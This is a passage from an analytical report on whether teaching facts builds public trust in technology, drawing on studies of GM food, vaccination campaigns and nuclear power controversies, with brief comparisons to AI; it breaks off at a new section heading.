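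The groups turned out to be much alike, to the researchers' surprise. Most participants knew little about genetics and said so, often with some embarrassment. (The overconfident opponents in Fernbach's surveys were at the extreme, and PABE recruited people who were not active in the dispute.) Few were firmly for or against GM food, and most saw good and bad in it. They kept returning to questions of this kind:

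- Why do we need it, and who will benefit?
- Who decided to develop it, and how?
- Why did nobody tell us before it was in our food?
- Can regulators stand up to large companies?
- What is the plan if something unforeseen goes wrong, and who will answer for it?

Participants grew more hostile as the sessions went on and they found no satisfactory answers. They drew on what they knew of institutions, most often citing BSE, or "mad cow disease", which they regarded as typical of how governments and companies handle risk. They did not ask for zero risk. They assumed that no one could foresee every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted officials who denied it.

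Facts about safety do not settle these questions. A shopper who accepts that GM maize is as safe to eat as any other maize may still object that the company collects the gains while she carries whatever risk remains, that she had no say, and that she cannot avoid it unless it is labelled. A course in genetics would not answer these objections, which concern fairness and control. A defender of the deficit model could reply that people should then learn how regulation works, which the participants also knew little about. That would help with some of the questions. For others, a truthful answer would not have reassured anyone, because the first GM ingredients had arrived without adequate labels.

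The participants' views of medicine support this reading. They accepted GM medicines more readily than GM food, although they understood the genetics of the medicines no better. They believed that with medicines, the patient who runs the risk also gets the benefit, a doctor explains the side effects, the patient can refuse, and someone monitors the product for harm after it goes on sale. Many did not know that GM medicines were already in use, so they were partly approving of an ideal. Still, ignorance of genetics cannot explain why the same people judged the two uses so differently.

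Marris and colleagues call it a myth that ignorance is the main cause of opposition to GM food, and they show how the myth reinforces itself. A 1999 European survey asked whether ordinary tomatoes lack genes while GM tomatoes have them. About 35% answered correctly, 35% answered incorrectly and 30% did not know. Officials and scientists routinely cited the result as proof that 70% of the public believed ordinary tomatoes have no genes, which doubles the true figure by including people who said they did not know.

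PABE has weaknesses. Discussion groups cannot show how common a view is. Brian Wynne, one of the lead researchers, was among the first critics of the deficit model, and the five national teams shared his general outlook and a common method. The teams concluded that this had not produced the similarity between countries, but they accepted that only other researchers could settle the matter.

Other evidence suggests that PABE understates plain fear of the food. When Fernbach's team asked people for their main reason for opposing GM food, 73% chose safety or health from a list that also offered social and political concerns. However, the survey sampled Americans online almost 20 years later, and each person could pick only one reason. The two findings are compatible if people worry about safety partly because they distrust whoever vouches for it. The British discussion groups fit that description,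 since they worried about health and suspected the government had already decided. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the steering board's summary of what the general public wanted, which included "clear and trusted answers" on health and the environment.

### Labels in Vermont

If people object to having no choice, giving them one might do more for trust than teaching them. A law in the American state of Vermont provides a rough test. Passed in 2014, it required packaged food to carry a plain notice such as "produced using genetic engineering" from 1 July 2016. A federal law replaced it within weeks, but labelled packets stayed on the shelves for months. Scientific bodies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had opposed compulsory labels, and a common fear was that shoppers would read them as warnings.

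Kolodinsky and Lusk combined 7,871 responses from telephone surveys in Vermont and online surveys elsewhere in the country. Both sets of surveys used a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers meant less favourable views of GM food.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | |
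| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The researchers estimated the effect by subtracting the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont. Average opposition in Vermont fell by 0.24 after the labels appeared, while opposition in the rest of the country rose by 0.04, so the labels seem to have lowered opposition by 0.28, or about 7%. The paper's headline figure, a 19% reduction, comes from a model that gives each place its own trend. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, and the model assumes it would have kept rising without them, which doubles the estimated effect.

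The table justifies less confidence than either number would alone. Opposition in Vermont peaked just before the labels and dropped sharply just after. By March 2017 it was back almost exactly at its level of three years earlier, as was concern in the rest of the country. The effect may have faded along with the labels, or the 2016 peak may have been temporary anyway. The surveys also asked Vermonters whether they supported GM ingredients in the food supply, but asked other Americans how worried they were about a health hazard in the next two weeks. The comparison works only if the difference between the questions stayed constant.

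The study shows fairly clearly that the labels did not frighten people. Vermonters were no more likely to have noticed or looked for information about GM food after the labels appeared than before, so any effect the labels had probably did not come from learning. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that the labels may have given people a greater sense of control. Lusk also offered Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, a simpler guess, that people saw the notice on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be all right.

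The same questions now arise for gene-edited crops. Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. The PABE participants worried more when a gene came from a distantly related organism, so editing should remove one source of their unease. It doesn't address their concerns about who benefits, who decided and whether shoppers can refuse. England's rules, which took effect in November 2025, let companies sell approved gene-edited food without a label, so shoppers there have about as little choice as the PABE participants had in 1998.

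## What did vaccination campaigns show?

Research on GM food mostly measures opinions, since shoppers have little chance to act on theirs when food is unlabeled. Vaccinations are recorded, so researchers can also measure what people do. They can therefore separate three effects of a message that campaigns often count as one. A message can correct a belief (the measles vaccine does not cause autism), change an intention (my next child will have it) or lead to a vaccination. Under the deficit model, correcting the belief should lead to the vaccination.

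### A correction that lowered intentions

The MMR vaccine protects against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested in a paper that the vaccine might cause autism. Large studies have since found no link, and the journal retracted the paper, but the rumour persisted.

Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested four ways of answering such fears on 1,759 American parents in the summer of 2011. The parents first answered eight questions about their attitudes to vaccines. About twelve days later, software randomly assigned each parent to one of four messages or to a text about feeding birds. Three messages used wording almost unchanged from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that advises Americans on vaccines, and the fourth consisted of photographs.

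| Message | Effect on beliefs | Effect on intention to give a future child MMR |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that MMR does not cause autism | Fewer parents agreed that some vaccines cause autism | Fell among the parents least favourable to vaccines |
| Symptoms and dangers of the three diseases | No clear change | No clear change |
| A mother's account of her baby in hospital with measles | More parents expected serious side effects | No clear change |
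| Photographs of children with the diseases | More parents agreed that some vaccines cause autism | No clear change |

Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes, the correction reduced belief that some vaccines cause autism but, surprisingly, also reduced intention to vaccinate. The share who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism was 8.9% after the text about birds and 5.1% after the correction. The share who said they were very likely to vaccinate a future child was 70% after the text about birds and 45% after the correction. (These percentages are estimates from a statistical model.) Nyhan and colleagues think that wary parents who lost one objection thought of others to defend their attitude. That resembles Kahan's identity-protective reasoning, although the experiment did not observe what the parents were thinking.

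These parents were hesitant about vaccines rather than committed opponents, which made them the people campaigns most need to reach. Their average attitude was at the midpoint of a five-point scale, and most of those who read about birds intended to vaccinate. If the team had measured only beliefs, it would have recorded the correction as a success.

The drop was measured in a small number of parents. If the 1,759 parents were split evenly across five groups and three levels of attitude, each combination would include about 117 people. The parents also answered questions about a hypothetical child, and the study did not track whether anyone skipped a real appointment.

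### Why one study is not the rule

The result became a standard example of the backfire effect, in which a correction drives people further from the position it supports. Later studies have seldom found this effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none strengthened the false belief it addressed. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that backfire effects were extremely rare, and that corrections usually fall short because their benefit fades or because messages from politicians and the media outweigh it.

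Research on vaccines points the same way, though not consistently. In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) again gave some parents a correction about MMR and others a passage about birds. The correction reduced fear of serious side effects but did not change belief in the autism link, the reverse of the 2011 pattern. The self-affirmation exercise, in which parents reflected on their own values, was meant to make them less defensive, but it did not make wary parents more willing to vaccinate. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, an expert's statistics on vaccine safety and effectiveness strengthened support for vaccines, and a parent's story about a child's side effect did little to weaken it.

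Frightening pictures have had mixed results too. The review *Nudging toward vaccination* describes an American study in which pictures of patients with preventable diseases improved parents' views of vaccines and their adherence to the schedule, but the study did not assign parents at random. Health agencies should still test their leaflets on hesitant parents, as Nyhan and colleagues recommend, though they have more reason to expect a leaflet to have no effect than to do harm.

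### Telling people what doctors think

The best evidence that information can change behaviour comes from the Czech Republic. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 9,650 doctors, conducted through the national medical chamber in February 2021, shortly before the vaccines became widely available. Of these doctors, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 2% did not, and the rest were unsure. A broadly representative sample of 2,101 Czech adults then guessed what share of doctors trusted the vaccines. The most common guess was 50%, and about nine in ten people guessed too low. People tended to picture an evenly divided profession rather than one solidly against the vaccines, perhaps because news programmes often pair a supporter with a sceptic.

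On 15 March 2021 the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers. They showed the charts only once, then asked all the adults about vaccination in eleven further surveys up to the end of November.

Two weeks after seeing the charts, people's average estimate of the share of doctors who trusted the vaccine was 5 percentage points higher than the comparison group's, and their intention to get vaccinated was about 3 points higher. From July, when any adult could have the vaccine, they were about 4 points more likely to have had at least one dose, and the gap remained in November. Since 70% to 75% of the comparison group had been vaccinated by then, the charts cut the number of unvaccinated people by roughly a seventh.

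Participants reported their own vaccinations, so some might have lied to please the researchers. Bartoš and colleagues had a different survey company ask the same people, and only two gave conflicting answers. They also asked for official vaccination certificates, and people who had seen the charts were as willing and able to provide one as people who had not. The doctors' survey is the weak point because only 24% of those invited replied, though about 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated.

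A defender of the deficit model may fairly claim this as a success, since people lacked a fact, researchers supplied it, and behaviour changed. But the fact was about what doctors thought, not how vaccines work. Few people can judge a clinical trial, so they rely on someone who can, and the Czech public was mistaken about doctors' views. The charts corrected that mistake, and because people trusted doctors, more of them got vaccinated. Bartoš and colleagues expect a smaller effect wherever people trust doctors less, and there should be no effect where the public already knows what doctors think. In the Czech data, the gain was concentrated among people who had underestimated doctors' support and those who had not meant to get vaccinated, though the researchers call this breakdown tentative.

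Messages about consensus have the further advantage that they need not repeat the rumour they answer, as *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* notes. In that American experiment, telling people how far medical scientists agree reduced belief in a link between vaccines and autism, though the sample was small and unrepresentative. The approach does not always work. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports research from December 2021 in which people who perceived more agreement among scientists supported vaccination more, but it found no evidence that the perception caused the support. Timing may explain part of the difference. Only 9% of the Czech sample had been vaccinated when the experiment began, so many people had yet to decide. By December, most people in rich countries who remained unvaccinated had had months to get a vaccine.

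A campaign about AI could copy the Czech message only on questions where a trusted profession broadly agrees. The expert optimism in Stanford HAI's figures is not a close equivalent, because many AI experts earn their living from AI, whereas the Czech doctors were reporting whether they would get vaccinated themselves.

### Openness lowers uptake and raises trust

Health authorities have to decide how much to say about a vaccine's drawbacks. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, comparing vague, reassuring messages with messages that openly stated either good or bad features of a vaccine.

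Openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* adds that openness about neutral and positive facts increased support. Openness therefore forces a trade-off between acceptance and trust only when the facts are negative.

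In that case the two goals conflict. An official whose target is the number of doses given this month has a reason to play down side effects, or at least not to dwell on them, while one who will need the public's cooperation in the next epidemic has a reason to disclose them. Petersen told the university that hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so a doctor can still discuss it with the patient. Someone who suspects a cover-up is harder to talk to, because they may think the doctor is part of it.

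The claim that openness helps later is partly a forecast, but a two-stage experiment supports it. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 people figures for a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine, some with a stated range of uncertainty. The range did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Participants then learned that the vaccine had done worse than expected, though still within the range. Confidence held up better among those who had seen the range, because the authority had in effect warned them.

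*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about the Covid-19 vaccine. Almost 35% said that communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 61% felt that it left out key information, and about 91% blamed communication they could not understand. Hesitant people may overstate such complaints to justify a decision they made for other reasons, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

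Communicating uncertainty does not always build trust. The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports on research in which messages that stressed uncertainty about vaccines raised the perceived risk and lowered both vaccination intentions and trust in the CDC. These results probably differ from Petersen's partly because Petersen's messages disclosed drawbacks, while the CDC has lately cast doubt on matters that researchers regard as settled. In November 2025 it changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. Authorities earn trust by admitting real uncertainty, but inventing uncertainty is as misleading as false reassurance. AI companies face a similar choice over how frankly to describe their systems' limits.

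### Raising uptake without changing minds

Most methods that reliably raise vaccination do not try to persuade people. *Increasing Vaccination* (2017), a research review by Noel Brewer and colleagues, found that few randomised trials had changed what people think and feel about vaccines, and that those few raised uptake only a little. The methods that worked best made it easier for people to act on intentions they already had.

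Reminders are the best-tested of these. A Cochrane systematic review by Julie Jacobson Vann and colleagues (2018) pooled 55 studies with about 139,000 participants and found that letters, calls and texts telling people a vaccine was due or overdue raised vaccination by about 8 percentage points on average. That is twice the Czech effect, although the two figures come from different vaccines and populations. Bartoš and colleagues make a closer comparison with similar low-cost nudges, the best of which had raised uptake by up to 5 points, about as much as their charts did.

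Defaults, meaning what happens if a person does nothing, can also affect whether people get vaccinated. In a 2010 American trial by Gretchen Chapman and colleagues, some university employees received an email giving them a time and place for a flu jab, which they could cancel, and others received an invitation to book one. In the first group 45% got vaccinated, compared with 33% in the second, even though the email giving the appointment contained no new argument for vaccination.

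Access matters most where services are poor. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2010) studied villages in Rajasthan, India, where clinics were often shut. Full immunisation of young children was 6% in the comparison villages, 18% in villages with reliable monthly vaccination camps, and 39% where the camps also gave parents lentils and a set of metal plates. The camps involved some persuasion, since a local worker explained the benefits of vaccination to mothers, but the lentils and plates gave parents no information about vaccines.

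A recommendation from one's own doctor or nurse also helps, but how they make it matters. In a trial in North Carolina, Brewer and colleagues trained staff at some clinics to announce that a child was due for the HPV vaccine, and staff at others to open a discussion about it. Six months later, uptake had risen about 5 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in clinics without training, while the discussion clinics showed no clear gain. For most parents the announcement worked like a default, and clinicians could still answer parents' questions.

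Methods such as text reminders can raise vaccination rates without changing people's opinion of the health service, so uptake is a poor measure of trust. Similarly, employees may use chatbots they distrust because their employer told them to. Reminders and similar methods also work only on people who are willing or undecided, and a text message does little to persuade someone who believes the authority sending it has lied.

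### Distrust that institutions earned

Some people have good grounds for that belief. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service studied 399 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, alongside 201 without it. Staff told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood", but the researchers wanted to observe the untreated disease and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The CDC was running the study by the time a newspaper exposed it in 1972.

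In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker (2018) compared groups before and after the Tuskegee study was exposed, according to how close they lived to Tuskegee. Older Black men, especially those living nearer, became more mistrustful of medicine, saw doctors less and died earlier. Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to a year and a half. That is a very large effect to infer from a comparison between regions, and other changes in the 1970s may account for some of it. Yet the deficit model does not easily explain the direction of the effect, because learning something true about a health agency made these men trust medicine less. Their distrust was reasonable, but most of the care they avoided would have helped them.

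Teaching people about vaccines does not address a grievance of this kind. Evidence that the institution has changed, such as consent rules and outside supervision, might address it, but this takes years to accumulate.

### Trust in American health agencies in 2025 and 2026

Trust in the CDC has recently fallen by an amount rarely seen in polls. The table shows the share of adults who trusted its health recommendations, according to *One Year In* (2026). This survey by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation questioned 2,205 adults and compared them with 3,343 surveyed a year earlier.

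| Group | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| College graduates | 80% | 46% |
| No college degree | 76% | 53% |
| Black adults | 77% | 43% |

Between the two polls, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed veteran vaccine scientists, and several senior officials resigned or accused him of forcing them out, according to Scientific American (2026). Changes announced by January 2026 cut the number of diseases against which the government routinely recommends vaccinating children from 17 to 11. Kennedy predicted that this would "rebuild trust in public health". In a poll later that month by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 53% of those who had heard about the change said it made them trust federal health agencies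 less, and 14% said it made them trust the agencies more.

Ignorance is unlikely to explain this fall in trust. Americans' knowledge of biology did not change much in twelve months, and college graduates lost more trust than people without a degree. Party loyalty explains much of the pattern, and graduates lean Democratic. Some of the fall was predictable. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Many Americans say they will lose trust in public health recommendations* (2025) reports that in March 2025, before most of the changes, 44% of adults expected to trust federal recommendations less under the new leaders. Republicans had turned against the CDC earlier. In 2020, 90% of them trusted it on the coronavirus, but in January 2026 fewer than half trusted it on vaccines.

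Democrats' trust fell by 58 points while Republicans' rose by only 4, although eight in ten Republicans approved of what the agencies were doing. If trust simply followed the party in office, Republicans should have gained about as much as Democrats lost. The imbalance fits trust asymmetry, the idea that bad events destroy trust more easily than good ones build it. Researchers developed this idea largely through work on nuclear power.

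People distrusted some parts of the public health system more than others. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026), summarising an Annenberg survey, reports that 67% of adults had confidence in the agencies' career scientists and 43% in their leaders. In the Harvard poll, 70% still trusted their local health department and 88% trusted doctors. Opinions of vaccines changed much less than opinions of the CDC. The share of adults who called childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% to 57%, and 77% still wanted schools to require them.

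Even so, KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes falling childhood vaccination rates, more exemptions from school requirements and a major return of measles. In October, shortly after an executive order by President Trump called for splitting MMR into three separate injections, KFF found that about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children. That belief no longer necessarily contradicts official advice, so a campaign that tells parents to trust the authorities could now reinforce the error.

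Doubts about vaccines began well before these changes. Ngaire Woods, who heads Oxford's school of government, wrote in The Manila Times in 2026 that 64% of Americans called vaccination extremely important in 2001 and 40% did in 2024. She blames declining trust in institutions more than any new evidence about vaccines, and expects AI to meet the same problem. Her column does not test this argument, but the Czech experiment supports one part of it, since people there acted on what they learned about doctors. American doctors have kept the public's trust while trust in the CDC has declined. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026) found that people with no clinician they trust are more likely to believe vaccine myths. A trusted clinician may protect against the myths, or people who believe them may avoid clinicians.

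## What did nuclear power campaigns show?

Nuclear power lacks two advantages that vaccines have. A vaccine mainly protects the person who takes it, and most people trust the doctor who recommends it. With nuclear power, customers cannot tell the electricity from any other kind, and the companies and ministries that vouch for a reactor are often the ones that want to build it. From the 1970s, governments and the nuclear industry tried to win people over with technical information. Otway, Maurer and Thomas (1978) argued in *Nuclear power* that these efforts rested on oversimplified theories.

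### What people mean by risk

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of risk* (1987). Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, as did a group of students. Fifteen experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts ranked medical X-rays, which also involve radiation, seventh, while the League members ranked them twenty-second.

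The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while the lay rankings followed it only loosely. To check whether lay people had the numbers wrong, the researchers also asked them to estimate the deaths. The League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but they still ranked it as the greatest risk. A campaign telling them that reactors kill few people in a normal year would have told them what they already believed.

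Slovic's group then had people rate hazards on many qualities, most of which clustered into two factors, dread and unknown risk. Dread is high for hazards that people cannot control, that could kill many at once, and whose risks fall on people who don't get the benefits. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their harm or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power was close to the extreme on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier lay people thought it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated, but dread had little to do with experts' risk ratings.

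The gap between expert and public views of risk need not be an error on either side. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000. Expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed) are 100 a year for both. Someone who prefers the first has made no arithmetic mistake. They may care that a single accident could empty a town, or that those who would die never agreed to the risk. Slovic wrote that there was "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. Lay people also sometimes have better facts than experts, as Cumbrian sheep farmers did after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

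A serious objection to treating dread as a mere difference of values is that acting on it can lead to deaths. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's closure of reactors after 2011 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced part of the lost electricity and polluted the air. Many lay people in Slovic's research also expected far more deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year than most experts thought plausible, and information could in principle correct that. But the experts' estimates were less certain for reactors than for handguns or airliners, where they could count the dead. They had to infer the risk of reactors from processes they only partly understood.

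### Why trust falls faster than it rises

If people can't check a reactor themselves, their view of it depends on whether they trust the people who run it. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argues that conflicts over risk come less from public ignorance than from social and political changes that steadily destroy trust.

Some of the evidence comes from an April 1992 survey in which Slovic gave 103 students a list of 45 invented news events about a large nuclear plant in their community. He asked whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and how strongly. The students had to treat each event as though it were the only one, according to the data record (Slovic 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*).

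Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. Many students gave the strongest possible rating to news that officials had lied to the government or falsified safety records. News that the plant was well run, or that its managers held regular public meetings, had little effect. The only favourable event with a large effect was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

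This is trust asymmetry, and Slovic offered several reasons for it. A lie or an accident is a definite event that makes the news, while a year of safe operation is not. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust then persists because people avoid those they distrust and so never see the evidence that might change their minds.

The survey was limited because it asked a small group of students to predict their own reactions. The good and bad events were also poorly matched. "Officials lied" is concrete and shocking, while much of the good news described what any competent plant should do. In 2005 Mathew White and Richard Eiser reported that the size of the asymmetry depended on how specific the information was and how dangerous people thought the hazard was. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) ran a similar survey about GM food in Britain and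 again found that bad news had more effect overall. However, people with firm views gave more weight to news that agreed with them, so part of the asymmetry may come from asking a sceptical public. Trust does recover in some cases, and the principle is best read as a tendency that is strongest where people are already suspicious.

### Ten debates and a referendum in Austria

Austria built its first nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, at an expected cost of 9 billion schillings (about $445 million). Opposition grew from 1975, during construction, and the government responded with a public information campaign centred on ten debates. Powell reported for Reuters in January 1977, in *Austria may turn its back on nuclear energy*, that both sides took part and were to prepare a statement for parliament, which would make the decision.

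The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, told reporters that the more involved he had become with nuclear power, the more safety issues remained unresolved. He said he would oppose further plants until someone found a way to dispose of the waste. Researchers who surveyed Austrians found that policy makers understood the public's beliefs quite accurately but underestimated how much psychological concerns counted against nuclear power.

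The government then sent its own report to parliament. Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria*, an account by opponents, calls the report extremely pro-nuclear and says it ignored facts that had come up in the government's own campaign. Opponents had suspected from the start that the campaign was meant to deceive, and the report convinced them they were right. They were not neutral, but others had reason to be suspicious too, because the government organised an open debate and then wrote the conclusion itself.

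The opposition People's Party withdrew its support for the plant in 1977, as House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* recounts. The government, trade unions and employers still wanted it. Kreisky called a referendum expecting to win, according to NPP Zwentendorf's *Before the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, and he linked the result to his political future. On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted against opening the plant, on a turnout of 64%. House of Austrian History puts the margin at about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the finished plant never ran.

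Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, argues that the vote indirectly became a contest between government and opposition. Some conservatives who would have accepted the plant had a reason to vote against Kreisky, and some socialists who disliked it had a reason to vote for him. If about 15,000 people had changed their minds, the result would have been reversed, so it should not be read as the public's verdict on the information campaign. *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria* argues that the controversy ended only after Chernobyl, and that political parties and interest groups did more than the protest movement to make opposition to nuclear power part of the national identity. The vote shows only that the campaign failed to win a majority for a plant that was already built and that most of the country's powerful institutions supported.

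### Sweden's study circles

Sweden tried a gentler method in the mid-1970s. Swedes have a long tradition of study circles, small groups of adults who meet over several weeks to read about and discuss a subject. The associations that run them often have ties to political parties, unions or churches. The government paid these associations to hold circles on energy and nuclear power before parliament decided its energy policy in 1975. About 80,000 of the country's roughly eight million people took part.

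Dorothy Nelkin and Michael Pollak, who compared public participation in Sweden, the Netherlands and Austria in 1977, reported that Sweden's study circles produced no consensus and left many members uncertain. Uncertainty was a reasonable response when scientists disagreed in public, and the circles may have worked well as education, but they did not produce the support that a believer in the deficit model would have expected. Sweden's Social Democrats lost power in 1976 after 44 years, and the Austrian chancellor Bruno Kreisky, like most observers at the time, blamed the nuclear issue. In Sweden's 1980 referendum, all three options involved eventually phasing out nuclear power, so voters could not choose a permanent nuclear programme.

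### Advertising nuclear waste in Nevada

The clearest failure took place in Nevada. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles from Las Vegas, the only site the Department of Energy would study for burying the country's most radioactive waste. Congress had dropped the rival sites in Texas and Washington state, and Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada" bill. The department's brochures did not help. In early 1990 the state's nuclear waste director listed at least 67 errors or misleading statements in one of them, including a claim that waste could not leak, as Nevada Nuclear Waste News' *Miller and Bryan Blast Yucca Mtn. Plan* (1990) reports. (That newsletter came from the state office fighting the project.)

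In 1991 the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, launched a campaign to change opinion in Nevada. *About CANWIN* (1993), a newsletter from the opposition group Citizens Against Nuclear Waste in Nevada, put the cost at $9 million. A popular former sportscaster presented television advertisements in which a train rammed a truck carrying a waste cask and the cask survived. Government scientists explained that the waste could not explode. According to a later Las Vegas Review-Journal article, another advertisement showed a fake fuel pellet in the bare hand of the nuclear engineer Dale Klein, who later chaired the federal agency that regulates nuclear power.

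*Nevada Bets Against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), an article by two critics of the public relations business, describes the plan behind the advertisements. The plan referred to the advertisements as "air cover" and included a "scientific truth response team" of government scientists. One of the campaign's designers trained the scientists to answer critics. The plan also proposed hiring local reporters to present the industry's side to other journalists. An electricity executive leaked documents about the plan late in 1991. A vice-president of the council had told a state commission on television that the purpose was "to inform and educate the public", and reporters presented that statement alongside the documents. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied each new advertisement, and a restaurant advertised its tomatoes by putting one through the cask tests. The industry eventually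 withdrew the advertisements.

Pollsters questioned Nevadans before, during and after the campaign:

| Survey | Against the repository | Ads made them more favourable | Ads made them less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1989, statewide | 69.4% | | |
| *Advertisements begin, October 1991* | | | |
| November 1991, for the industry | 73.8% | under 15% | 32% |
| June 1992, Las Vegas area | 74% | 3.3% | almost 41% |
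| 1994 | 69% | 10% | almost 30% |

The 1992 figures come from *Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992), which is based on interviews with 701 people, 65% of whom had come across the advertisements. Its figures in the last two columns are for trust in the government to build the repository, while the other surveys measured support for the repository. The 1994 figures come from WISE News Communique (1994), an anti-nuclear newsletter.

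The first column shows that opposition was about the same in 1994 as in 1989, and the changes in between are small enough to reflect different samples and questions. People often cite the last column as proof that the campaign backfired, and opponents wrote in their newsletter that opposition had increased. But if twice as many viewers had really turned against the repository as towards it, total opposition should have moved more. Many of those who said the advertisements made them less supportive were probably opposed already and were expressing irritation. The industry spent $9 million and annoyed many viewers without measurably increasing support.

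Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada Initiative*, blame the failure on managers who misunderstood the controversy and whose covert manipulation became public, but most of all on a lack of trust. The 1992 interviews support the point about trust. In those interviews, 56% of respondents said their view of the risks would probably change if a neutral source reported that the risks were greater than they thought, and 46% said it would if a neutral source reported that they were smaller. Only 33% said new information from the Department of Energy would probably change their view, and 78% believed the department understated the risks. The researchers worked for the state agency that opposed the project, so their questions deserve some suspicion, but the industry's pollsters had found similar disbelief.

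That distrust had a basis. Federal investigators had documented contamination at 124 of the department's 127 nuclear facilities, and the energy secretary's own task force concluded that distrust of the department was "not irrational". When Mushkatel and Pijawka asked what might help, 64% said public access to the department's scientific information and decisions would improve their trust at least somewhat, and 63% said the same of giving the public or the state more control. In about a quarter of the answers to an open question, respondents said nothing would help.

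Better schooling did not remove fear of nuclear power either. In *Word Images as Policy Instruments*, Conary, Soden and Carns asked 406 residents of the Las Vegas area in the autumn of 1991 what came to mind when they heard the word "nuclear". Better-educated people were more likely to mention fear, death or undesirable effects. Kahan's national survey found that concern about nuclear power fell as knowledge of science rose. The results may differ because education is not the same as scientific knowledge, and because the Las Vegas respondents, unlike most of Kahan's, lived near the proposed site for the country's nuclear waste.

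### South Korea's 471 citizens

In 2017 President Moon Jae-in of South Korea, who had promised to move the country away from nuclear power, suspended construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that were more than a quarter complete. He left the decision about finishing them to a public deliberation and said the government would respect the result. A committee led by a retired Supreme Court judge surveyed about 20,000 people and selected a group of them that matched the population by age, sex, region and opinion on the reactors. The 471 members who finished the process read materials from both sides, took an online course, and spent three days in October hearing and questioning supporters and opponents.

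At the start, 36.6% of participants wanted to finish the reactors, 27.6% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. By the end, when they had to choose, 59.5% were for finishing and 40.5% against. Support rose most among people in their twenties, from about 18% to 57%. National polls during those months stayed close to an even split, so the change probably came from the process rather than the news. Construction resumed within weeks.

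This is the best result for the deficit model from nuclear power. Citizens learned about the technology and came to support a project they had been unsure of. But more than half of them also recommended that South Korea reduce its reliance on nuclear power, and fewer than one in ten wanted to expand it. They supported finishing two reactors on which the country had already spent well over a trillion won, which is not the same as supporting nuclear power in general. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the debate, because no comparison group received the facts without the debate.

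### Towns that could refuse

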